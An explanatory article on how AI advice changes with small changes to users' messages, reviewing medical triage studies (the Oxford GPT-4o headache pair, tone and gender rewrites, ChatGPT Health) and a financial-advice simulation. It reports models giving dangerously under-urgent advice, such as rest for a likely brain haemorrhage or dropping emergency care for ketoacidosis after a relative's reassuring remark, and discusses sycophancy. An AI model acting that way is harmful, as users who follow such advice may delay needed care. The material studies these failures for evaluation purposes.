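# Sensitivity of AI advice to small input changes, and why users do not see it

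## What does it mean for AI advice to be sensitive to small changes in the input?

An advisory system is an AI system that recommends a course of action to a person. This includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, when people ask them about symptoms, savings or contracts, as well as specialised tools for medical triage or investment. The recommendation is the action the output advises, for example "go to hospital", not the words used to express it. Input sensitivity means that the recommendation depends on changes to the input that ought to make no difference, such as a misspelling, a new order of sentences or a stray remark about the user's job. Advice has to depend on the input in some way, so the difficulty is deciding which changes ought to matter.

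In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to use a chatbot to work out what to do. In two widely reported conversations, participants with the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding on the surface of the brain), used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both described a bad headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o told one participant that the cause might be a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. It correctly advised the other to go to the emergency room.

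### What differed between the two messages

*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) gives the wording of both messages and quotes Andrew Bean, the study's lead author: "Very, very small words make very big differences." One such word is "suddenly". Bean and colleagues note beside the transcripts that only the participant who got the correct advice mentioned a sudden onset.

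That is clinical information. NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, lists a "thunderclap" headache as a red-flag symptom of subarachnoid haemorrhage. This is a sudden, severe headache that typically peaks within one to five minutes, and NICE advises clinicians to take a careful history of how fast it came on. The Medical Protection Society's *NICE advice for subarachnoid haemorrhage updated following input from MPS* (2020) calls instantaneous onset the cardinal symptom and adds that the headache is not always severe, so "suddenly" probably matters more than "worst ever". The messages also differed in other ways.

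| | Message that brought "rest" | Message that brought "emergency room" | Weight for a suspected haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Not mentioned | "Suddenly", twice | Red flag |
| Severity | "Terrible" | "The worst headache ever" | Some, though severity varies |
| Neck | Stiff, cannot look down | Stiff | Recognised sign in both; limited bending is a further one |
| Light | Hurts the eyes | Cannot stand it | Recognised sign in both |
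| Concentration | Not mentioned | Cannot concentrate | Unclear |
| Request | None | Asks what action to take | None |

A doctor who had only these two texts would have more reason to worry about the second writer, so the more urgent advice to that writer was justified. The fault lies in the advice to the first writer, whose "terrible headache" message already mentioned neck stiffness, sensitivity to light and difficulty bending the neck, all of which appear on NICE's list of further signs. For an unexplained acute severe headache, the guideline recommends a high index of suspicion and asking about onset. GPT-4o's reply contained no question. Both participants had been told in the scenario that the headache began suddenly, on an evening at the cinema, so a single question might well have elicited this. In a longer reprint of the same article, CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently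 wrong, study shows*, Bean asks whether users should have to know which symptoms to highlight, or whether the model is partly responsible for asking.

The pair is a weaker example of input sensitivity than the coverage suggests, because the two texts have similar wording but differ in a fact that doctors specifically look for.

### The study behind the pair

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and collected 2,400 responses between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-level scale: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency (A&E), or an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or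 trusted websites.

When given the full scenario text directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People working with the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs.

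Part of the gap comes from what people left out. The researchers closely read 30 randomly selected conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed, and in 7 of those 16 the user added more later. Leaving out "suddenly" is therefore an ordinary omission. Bean and colleagues present the opposite advice as an extreme case, and it doesn't show how often similar messages get contrary recommendations. According to OpenAI, the model that gave this advice has since been retired. The company told the New York Times that, based on internal data, its newer models answer health questions significantly better.

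### Why one answer per message is not enough

Even if the two messages had contained exactly the same facts, the pair would not show that the wording caused the different responses. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the reason for the difference isn't known (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). One possible reason is chance, because language models generate text partly at random.

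A model receives a prompt, meaning all the text that reaches it: the user's message, but also any instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier conversation and retrieved documents, much of which the user may never see. From the prompt the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. That drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how evenly it spreads its choices. If the model gives token *i* the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

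p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T).

Suppose two openings for a reply have probabilities of 70% and 30% when *T* is 1. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities are about 84% and 16%, and as *T* approaches zero the probability of the likelier opening approaches 100%. Early tokens matter a great deal because the model computes every later token based on them. The reply that advised rest began with an expression of sympathy, and the one that advised the emergency room began with "Seek immediate medical attention". A reply that starts in one of these ways is unlikely to end with the advice given in the other.

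Run-to-run variation is the difference between outputs when exactly the same input is submitted more than once. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, a validation study of ten OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, measured it by submitting 45 patient cases ten times each and calculating Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With a plain prompt, the median kappa across models was 0.766. GPT-4o, the model in the Oxford pair, scored 0.708 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.963, while the later GPT-5.1 Thinking scored lowest at 0.689. Results were similar at a low temperature setting, so lowering the temperature does not reliably remove the variation.

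This also happens outside triage. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* repeatedly gave medical liability cases to ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral AI's chatbot. The conclusions varied in 5 of 27 groups of identical requests, and 4 of those 5 groups concerned the most complex cases.

A single pair of conversations is weak evidence that wording changed the advice. Suppose GPT-4o had a 50% chance of advising the emergency room for either message, so that the wording made no difference. Two users who each asked once would still get the observed result, rest for the "terrible headache" and emergency care for the "worst headache ever", 25% of the time. If the chance were instead 10% for the first message and 90% for the second, they would get that result 81% of the time. The observed result is therefore only about three times as likely in the second case as in the first. Even that ratio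 overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked a striking example from roughly sixty GPT-4o conversations about the same scenario. With that many conversations, opposite replies to similar messages would be easy to find if the model gave each reply about half the time.

Some evidence suggests that chance plays a smaller role than this. Bean and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient, ten for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the final course of action was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. But the simulated patient was given the scenario and made the final choice itself, so the consistency may come from the patient rather than the advice.

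Let P(r | x) be the probability of recommendation *r* given prompt *x*. Run-to-run variation is the spread of P(r | x) for a fixed *x*. Input sensitivity is a difference between P(r | x) and P(r | x′), where *x′* is a version of the prompt that should get the same advice. A single reply to each prompt is one draw from each distribution, so telling the two effects apart requires submitting each prompt repeatedly and comparing the results statistically.

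Measuring this sensitivity also requires control over the whole prompt. According to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, the Oxford team queried the models through a programming interface, without the contextual instructions that consumer products normally add. In everyday use, two people can type identical messages and still submit different prompts because only one of them has a chat history.

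### Which changes should matter

A perturbation is a small change made to an input to test whether the output changes. Whether a tester should expect a different output depends on how the perturbation affects the information in the prompt. The headache scenario can illustrate each kind of perturbation.

- A meaning-preserving change alters wording, spelling, format or order and leaves the stated facts and the question the same. Writing "my neck is stif" is one. The recommendation should stay put.
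- An irrelevant detail is added or altered information that should not affect the recommendation in the case at hand. The patient in the scenario studies electrical engineering, and the advice should be the same if he studies history.
- A relevant fact is information that bears on the right course of action. Sudden onset is one, and adding it should make the advice more urgent or leave it at an urgency that is already high enough.

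Whether a detail is relevant depends on the case. In two of the Oxford conversations, the model narrowly expanded on a single term that was not central to the scenario, in one case "Saudi Arabia". But for a patient with fever and a cough, recent travel there could matter a good deal because of the MERS coronavirus. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the New York Times that it takes much experience to work out which elements of a case are important. Studies of health advice therefore tend to rely on physicians to judge what is irrelevant.

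Researchers state the requirement for changes that should not matter as an equation. In the notation of Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, a model *f* is invariant under a transformation *g* if

f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x.

For advice, *f(x)* has to stand for the recommendation, since two replies can differ in every word and still recommend the same thing. Outputs also vary from run to run, so the equation has to hold between distributions of recommendations: P(r | g(x)) = P(r | x).

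Invariance alone is cheap to achieve. A system that answers every message with "go to A&E" satisfies the equation perfectly and is useless. Pres and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they warn that training for consistency can produce overly conservative models that avoid contradiction trivially. A second requirement has to rule such systems out. Let *u* be the urgency of a recommendation on the five-level scale and let *h* add a fact that raises the risk. The directional requirement is then

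u(f(h(x))) ≥ u(f(x)),

with a strict rise wherever the added fact calls for one. Sometimes the size of the proper change is known as well as its direction. If every date in a contract moves back by a week, the advised deadline should move back by a week too. Pres and colleagues call this stronger property equivariance and write it f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where *g′* is the matching change to the output.

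Taken at face value, the Oxford pair meets the directional requirement, because the advice changed from self-care to emergency care when the description included a sudden onset. But a system can respond correctly to a new fact and still give dangerous advice when that fact is missing.

A third condition comes from work on fairness. Dwork, Hardt, Pitassi, Reingold and Zemel, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), proposed that similar people should receive similar outcomes, and wrote it as

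D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here *M* assigns each person a distribution over outcomes, *D* measures how far apart two such distributions are, and *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If *D* is the largest gap in probability for any outcome or set of outcomes and *d* is 0.1, the two people's chances of being told "go to hospital" may differ by at most ten percentage points. When *d* is zero, the condition becomes invariance. The condition suits advisory systems well because it allows for chance and for differences of degree, but it depends on the choice of *d*, which the 2012 paper treats as a central difficulty. The two headache messages would be close together if *d* counted changed letters, but they are further apart on any clinically sensible measure, largely because of one word.

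### From conditions to tests

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh turned requirements of this kind into a practical testing framework called CheckList. They borrowed from software engineering the practice of testing a program's behaviour without looking inside it. They tested, among other things, software that judges whether a tweet about an airline is positive or negative. An invariance test swaps one place name for another, or adds a typing error, and passes if the judgement stays the same. A directional test adds a plainly negative sentence and fails if the judgement becomes more favourable. A simpler kind of CheckList test uses easy cases with known answers.

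Invariance and directional tests are useful because the tester need not know the correct answer. Someone has to judge only that a misspelling should change nothing, or that sudden onset should not lower the urgency, and a computer can then generate thousands of variants. But a system can pass these tests and still give wrong advice. If it advises rest for the "terrible headache" message, and again for the same message with "stif" in it, it passes the invariance test even though both answers wrongly keep the patient at home. The cases with known answers are meant to catch such errors.

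Research on this kind of sensitivity predates today's chatbots. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples. Jia and Liang applied the idea to text in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), adding distracting sentences to passages without changing the correct answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. The largest difference they found was 76 accuracy points, on LLaMA-2-13B, a small 2023 model that is now several generations old. The tasks were classification-style, with a few worked examples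 in the prompt. The result showed that formatting alone could have a very large effect, but it doesn't estimate how much AI advice varies today.

### The disputed middle

Many changes don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. A user may write "it's probably nothing", sound frightened, or report that a sister thinks it is a migraine. These details aren't symptoms, but each might be weak evidence about one.

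A relative's remark can contain an observation or a diagnosis. When a patient with a possible haemorrhage has difficulty describing the symptoms, NICE advises clinicians to ask anyone who saw them begin. A system should therefore use "My sister says I suddenly grabbed my head" as evidence of how the symptoms began. "My sister says it's a migraine" is a diagnosis from someone with no stated expertise and deserves far less weight, though perhaps not zero if she has watched the patient's migraines for years.

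Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answer towards what the user appears to believe, as a failure of invariance. In their view, the answer should stay the same when only the user's revealed preference changes, because the task is the same. This is persuasive for factual questions but less so for advice, where a preference is often part of the question. Someone who says that she would lose sleep over a falling share price has given a good reason to recommend a different savings plan. Pres and colleagues leave open when consistency makes a model more robust and when it produces what they call "harmful rigidity".

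Suppose a phrase is 1.2 times as common among people who have a condition as among people who do not. If the probability of the condition was 10%, hearing the phrase raises it to just under 12%. The advice should change only if the threshold for sending someone to hospital lies between those two values. Such a change can be legitimate in a single case, so one instance does not show that the system is faulty. Across a large and varied set of cases, however, few should be that close to the threshold. If an anxious tone or a sister's guess changes the recommendation in a third of them, the system is giving weak evidence far too much weight. Testers can leave input changes that carry weak evidence out of the invariance tests, and state beforehand in which direction, and how far, each may reasonably move the advice.

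### When a change in advice is material

A change in AI advice is material if it would alter what a user who follows the advice does. "Go to the emergency room" and "seek immediate medical attention" differ only in wording, but "rest in a dark room" is materially different from both. Although the reply that advised rest also told the user to consult a professional if the symptoms persisted or worsened, a person who followed it would have waited first, and NICE warns that the risk of renewed bleeding is highest in the first 24 hours.

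With that definition, a tester can compute a flip rate, the share of cases in which a perturbation changes the recommendation. The rate depends on how finely the tester divides the possible actions. The Oxford study used five levels of care, and the study of ten OpenAI models used three: emergency, non-emergency and self-care. A shift from a routine GP appointment to same-day urgent primary care counts as a flip on the five-level scale but not on the three-level one, even though it may mean the patient is seen that afternoon instead of next week. Flip rates from studies with different scales are therefore not directly comparable, even when the perturbations are the same.

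## How much does health advice change?

Researchers measure input sensitivity in health advice by rewriting patients' messages without changing the medical facts and counting how often the recommendation changes. With models from 2023 and 2024, these rewrites changed the advice on whether to stay at home in roughly 5 to 13 more cases per hundred than resubmitting the same message did. Of two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for all 16 versions of the same emergency, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 almost always stopped recommending it when the message included a reassuring remark. These tests isolate the effect of non-medical changes better than the Oxford pair of headache messages, which differed in a fact that doctors look for.

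### Typos, tone and gender in patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues rewrote just over 200 patient messages in nine ways each. Some messages came from a Reddit forum where doctors answer health questions. The others were questions from cancer patients, attached to case summaries that GPT-4 had written. The researchers first removed cases in which the patient's sex matters medically, such as ovarian or prostate cancer.

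Four models replied to the messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Llama-3-8B then judged, yes or no, from each reply whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in to be seen, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. To account for run-to-run variation, the researchers also resubmitted the original messages and subtracted the rate at which the advice changed. The figures below give the remaining change in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

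| Rewrite | Change in advice on staying at home | Change in advice on being seen | Moves from care to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
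| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| All uppercase | 5.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

The rows for whitespace and lowercase are the most informative, because these changes have no medical meaning. Colourful language had the largest effect, and it led the models to tell more patients to look after themselves. If dramatic wording indicated greater severity, the advice should have become more cautious, not less.

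On average, the rewrites shifted about 4.6 percentage points of the advice from care to self-care. Wrong advice to stay at home rose by about 4.1 points, measured against clinicians' answers, which were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. Overall accuracy did not change, so reporting only average accuracy would have hidden the problem.

Under most rewrites, the models were more likely to change their advice about whether to come in for female patients than for male patients, and more likely to wrongly tell women that they did not need to. With extra whitespace, the error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for female patients. Similar gaps appeared when Gourabathina and colleagues removed all gender markers and grouped the patients by the gender that each model guessed. But the women and men in these datasets wrote about different complaints, so the gaps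 may not come from gender itself.

The researchers also tested more than 1,300 cases based mostly on medical exam questions, including in simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, but this was the accuracy of the diagnosis, not the advice. One limitation of the main experiment is that it used Llama-3-8B, a small model, both to write the tone and gender rewrites and to classify the replies, though the researchers checked samples of its output by hand. A simple program, rather than a model, made the whitespace, typing and capitalisation changes.

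### Are human readers steadier?

Doctors also respond to how patients talk, but Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that changes of gender and tone affected AI models more than they affected the study's "clinicians", who were 36 medical students. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a larger Palmyra-Med. Models and students answered the same three questions about 800 texts, with three students reading each text.

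That conclusion depends on an unsuitable measure. The researchers used mutual information, which expresses how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the rewritten one:

I = Σ<sub>a,b</sub> P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Here *a* and *b* are the yes-or-no answers to the two versions. A high value is meant to indicate stability, but mutual information is also low when a system nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommends self-care in half of all cases and changes one answer in ten after a rewrite scores about 0.53 bits. A model that recommends self-care in only 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores about 0.14 bits. The models in this study almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended a test or other resource, so their low scores may reflect one-sided answers as much as unstable ones.

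For changes of format, the researchers counted changed answers directly and found the opposite result. They had two AI agents act out a case as a conversation between doctor and patient, then had GPT-4 summarise what the patient said. With the summaries, the students recommended self-care over 30% more often and resources about 20% less often than with the original case descriptions, while the models' average answers barely changed.

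Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the generated texts may have left out or obscured clinical information, which would make it reasonable for the students to give different advice. Different students also read the different versions, and they agreed only slightly with one another on the summaries, so some of the apparent change is disagreement between students.

### A comparison with practising physicians

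In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, instead of students. The researchers built 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases and collected 7,356 physician annotations and about 226,000 responses from five models. For each case, they used the majority view of three physicians who read the original version as the correct answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

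GPT-4o made four kinds of rewrite: gender swapped, gender removed, colourful tone and uncertain tone. The tone changes were mild, adding at most one or two words per sentence. For example, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The researchers changed the tone only in the Reddit posts and the cancer patients' messages, since the exam-style cases are not in a patient's own words.

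On the original texts, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Rewriting the texts in a colourful tone lowered accuracy by 10.11 points for GPT-4o and by 15.91 points for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by more than 12 points under every kind of rewrite.

Colourful tone also lowered the physicians' accuracy, from 88.1% to 83.1% on the Reddit posts and from 89.9% to 85.0% on the cancer messages. GPT-4o lost about 10 points on each, so the difference attributable to the model is closer to 5 points than to 10. It may be somewhat larger, because the physicians' scores on the original texts are inflated by the fact that each physician's answer counted towards the majority that defined the correct one.

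A small change in wording can change the models' advice. In one case, a cancer patient described a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. In the uncertain version, the patient had "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. A majority of the physicians wanted to see the patient and order a test or referral in both versions. Four of the five models, including GPT-4o, recommended both steps for the original message and neither for the uncertain version. In another case, a patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. All five models recommended a test or referral for the uncertain version, though neither they nor the physicians had recommended one for the original.

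The advice can move in either direction, so the results do not support a general rule that an odd tone makes AI advice too relaxed or too cautious. The 2025 study of typing errors and tone found a shift towards self-care, whereas *Sense and Sensitivity* found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewrites often made this worse. The two studies used different models and asked for the advice differently. In the earlier study, the models answered the patient freely and another model classified the reply. In the later one, they answered yes or no as a "clinical decision support system".

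In the newer study, MedGemma-27B, Google's open medical model, was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men at judging whether the patient should be seen. After the gender swap, when the texts described those women as men, it was still 5.5 points less accurate on their cases. The gap in this model therefore came largely from the complaints rather than the stated gender. Most of the other gaps were too small to distinguish from chance.

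### When the physicians' answer did not change

A rewrite may have altered the case. "Some difficulty swallowing" is arguably milder than "difficulty swallowing", and a model might be right to respond to the difference. To address this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the three questions, using only cases in which the physician majority gave the same answer to the original and the rewrite. They also recalculated the original accuracy on the cases they kept. This restriction removed between roughly a tenth and a quarter of the cases, depending on the question and the rewrite.

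| | Accuracy on all original texts (%) | Change in stable cases, all four rewrites (points) | Change in stable cases, colourful tone only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | −3.6 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9 | −13.0 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1 | −14.2 | −13.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

The last column averages the published results for the three questions. For GPT-4o, this average is the fair comparison with the 10-point loss, because the −3.6 also includes the gender rewrites, which affected the model less. About half of GPT-4o's loss under colourful tone therefore disappears when the cases on which the physicians changed their answer are excluded.

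The remaining half is good evidence of input sensitivity. In these cases, physicians who read the rewrite answered no differently from those who read the original, which suggests that the rewrite had not changed what the patient needed. The models still did worse on the rewrites. Run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain this, because it affects both versions and would not by itself lower the average accuracy on one of them.

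However, we can learn little from the re-analysis about how consistent the physicians are. It keeps only cases in which their majority answer stayed the same, so their accuracy could hardly have changed much. As the researchers acknowledge, an unchanged yes or no also does not prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. A physician may find the patient slightly less worrying in the rewritten text and still want to see them.

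The table also understates how often the advice changed. Each changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. If 8% of answers became wrong and 7% became right, accuracy would fall by one point even though 15% of answers had changed. MedGemma's small loss in accuracy may therefore hide many changed answers. Its accuracy was also low to begin with. A system that gave the more common answer to every question would have scored about 84% on this benchmark, well above MedGemma, and would never have changed its advice.

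The results for DeepSeek and Qwen may also partly reflect unintended changes that GPT-4o made whenever it rewrote the text. On whether the patient should be seen, DeepSeek lost between 21 and 24 points in the stable cases, whether the rewrite changed the tone or only the pronouns. Such similar losses from different changes suggest a common cause. A neutral rewrite, with no change of tone or gender, would have helped to separate the effect of rewriting from that of the intended change, but the benchmark does not include one.

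### A reassuring remark and ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) reports a test of the product itself, carried out in January 2026, days after OpenAI released this consumer health tool. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers varied four things in each: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message contained an "anchoring" remark that played down the symptoms, as a relative might. Each of the four had two options, which gave 16 versions per case and 960 responses in total. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

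Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the remark did. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, a summary for clinicians, gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift in the recommendation, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds of an event with probability *p* are p/(1 − p), so how many people would get different advice also depends on how often the recommendation would shift without the remark. An odds ratio of 11.7 would raise a 2% chance of a shift to about 19%, and a 10% chance to about 57%.

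One peer reviewer pointed out that the shift was significant only in the edge cases, which made up half of the set. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain that the model is already most uncertain in these cases, whereas clear cases contain strong clinical signals. A relative's reassurance may sometimes be a good reason to change a close decision, but an effect this large suggests that ChatGPT Health gave it far too much weight.

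The lack of a significant effect of race and gender is reassuring about average bias, but the advice may still change in individual cases. If describing the patient as a woman made the advice more urgent in five cases and less urgent in five others, the average effect would be zero even though ten recommendations had changed.

The study attracted attention mainly for another result, that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The reviewer counted only four emergency descriptions among the clear cases. With 16 versions of each, 51.6% would be 33 of 64 responses. These descriptions covered only asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), and most of the errors concerned asthma. In additional tests, the tool correctly identified textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

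The researchers also noticed that, in one case, adding laboratory values to a message about suicidal thoughts stopped ChatGPT Health from displaying its crisis message. This did not hold up as a general pattern. When they repeated the test with seven cases and 224 responses, the crisis message appeared unpredictably, and the laboratory values no longer explained when it did.

### Did the answer format cause the errors?

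In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argued in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the emergency result was largely a product of the test. Unlike most people's messages to a chatbot, the test's prompts required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter from A to D, rely only on the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

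The researchers wrote 17 scenarios of their own and gave them to five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose the correct urgency in 63.6% of trials with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages and free replies. The difference was most striking in an asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times when it had to pick a letter and recommended it all 25 times when it could answer freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 0 and 25. Both Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

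This is strong evidence that the format can determine the measured error rate, at least in that case, but weaker evidence that the format explains the errors of ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product, which was unavailable in Australia, and some of their results suggest a different explanation. When they used the original study's exact prompts for asthma, including the requirement to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care for all 16 versions. When they removed the exam instructions from one of those prompts, its advice became less urgent in both repeats. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the free replies. They agreed 94.7% of the time in the main experiment, but for three replies in this smaller check, one judge assigned the highest urgency and the other the lowest.

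Even if the criticism is right about the error rate, the evidence of sensitivity remains. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared messages with and without the reassuring remark in the same format, so the format alone cannot have produced the difference. The format may have enlarged the difference, because in a borderline case a slight change in the model's assessment can push a forced answer into the next category, whereas a free reply might mention both options.

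The critics' data contain further signs of sensitivity. They presented their asthma case as a structured clinical description, in lay language and as a very short message, each time requiring the model to answer with a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 chose emergency care in all five runs with the clinical description, none with the lay version and all five with the short message. GPT-5.2 chose it in none, four and five runs, respectively. The short message left out some of the history, so this isn't a pure test of wording, but the lay version was meant to preserve the main clinical content. The demand for a letter is also part of the prompt, and it changed the measured recommendation for the same patient in three of the five models.

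### How far the numbers apply to newer models

Most of the figures above come from models released between 2023 and early 2025. The clearest results on newer models come from the critics, who reran the original ChatGPT Health prompts for all 16 versions of the two emergencies. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| | Asthma, no remark | Asthma, with remark | Ketoacidosis, no remark | Ketoacidosis, with remark |
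|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the difference in the ketoacidosis case is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the remark had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 times. The asthma difference could easily be due to chance. Ketoacidosis is an emergency whatever a relative thinks of it, so the change in advice is material, and the relative's remark doesn't justify it even as weak evidence. The same model had recommended emergency care in every run of the critics' own version of the ketoacidosis case.

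GPT-5.2 made no errors in 32 responses, but those responses covered only two cases. Even if they were independent, a true error rate of up to about 9% would be compatible with that result. The same model's advice was much less stable in the critics' asthma case, where it depended on both the wording and the answer format.

More accurate models are not always more stable either. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B on the original texts differed by only about two points, yet Qwen lost more than three times as much accuracy in the stable cases. GPT-5.3 Instant, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues added after their main experiment, was the most accurate of their six models with ordinary patient messages. But on the lay-language asthma message, it did worse when it could answer freely than when it had to pick a letter.

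The percentages therefore should not be applied to newer models. The 13-point change under colourful tone is an average across four older models, and even among models of the same age the losses ranged from about 1 point to 14. The type of failure does carry over, since a reassuring remark strongly affected both ChatGPT Health and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Finding out how often a particular current system fails in this way requires testing that system with the instructions and answer format its users encounter.

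## How much does advice on money, law, morals and policy change?

Questions about money or policy often have no single correct answer, so studies in these areas mostly measure how much the advice changes, not how often it becomes wrong. The most detailed study is *AI Financial Advice* (2026), by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, economists at MIT and Stanford. They asked 1,000 US adults each to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They discarded responses that were too vague or failed a check for AI-generated text, and sent the messages of the remaining 952 people to GPT-5.2.

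They then simulated a lifetime of following the answers. Each year from age 22, every simulated person receives a message written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replies, a smaller model converts the reply into dollar amounts, and the simulation applies pay changes, job losses and market returns before the next year starts. To compare women and men, the researchers ran the simulation once with only women's messages and once with only men's, keeping the economic luck the same.

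The women's messages led to an average of $60,000, or 4.1%, less wealth at age 60 than the men's. The amounts saved were nearly identical, and the gap came mainly from the investment advice, which put an average of 2.94 percentage points less of the women's savings into shares. The gap was larger for recent AI use, as messages from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to $100,000 less than messages from people who had.

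### What people wrote and what the model inferred

Women may get different advice because they write different messages or because the model responds to their gender. To separate these explanations, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

Y = β<sub>D</sub> × (a woman wrote the message) + β<sub>S</sub> × (the label says "woman") + controls,

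where *Y* is the recommended change, in one year, in the share of savings held in diversified equity funds. The controls account for age, income and employment. The estimates were −0.96 percentage points for β<sub>D</sub> and −0.54 for β<sub>S</sub>. About two-thirds of the total of 1.50 points therefore came from what people had written, and one-third from the label.

These fractions are not shares of the $60,000, which builds up over decades and comes from the original messages, most of which did not mention gender.

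β<sub>D</sub> combines differences in what people asked with differences in how they phrased it. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and certificates of deposit (fixed-term savings accounts). IBTimes UK's *More Women Are Turning to AI for Financial Advice* nevertheless attributes the whole wealth gap to "question wording".

Racial labels had almost no effect. Saying "I am Black" instead of "I am White" changed the recommended share by 0.03 points, and saying "I am Asian" changed it by −0.16. Neither change differs significantly from zero. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that safeguards are most likely to catch an explicit statement of race, so names or dialect might still affect the advice.

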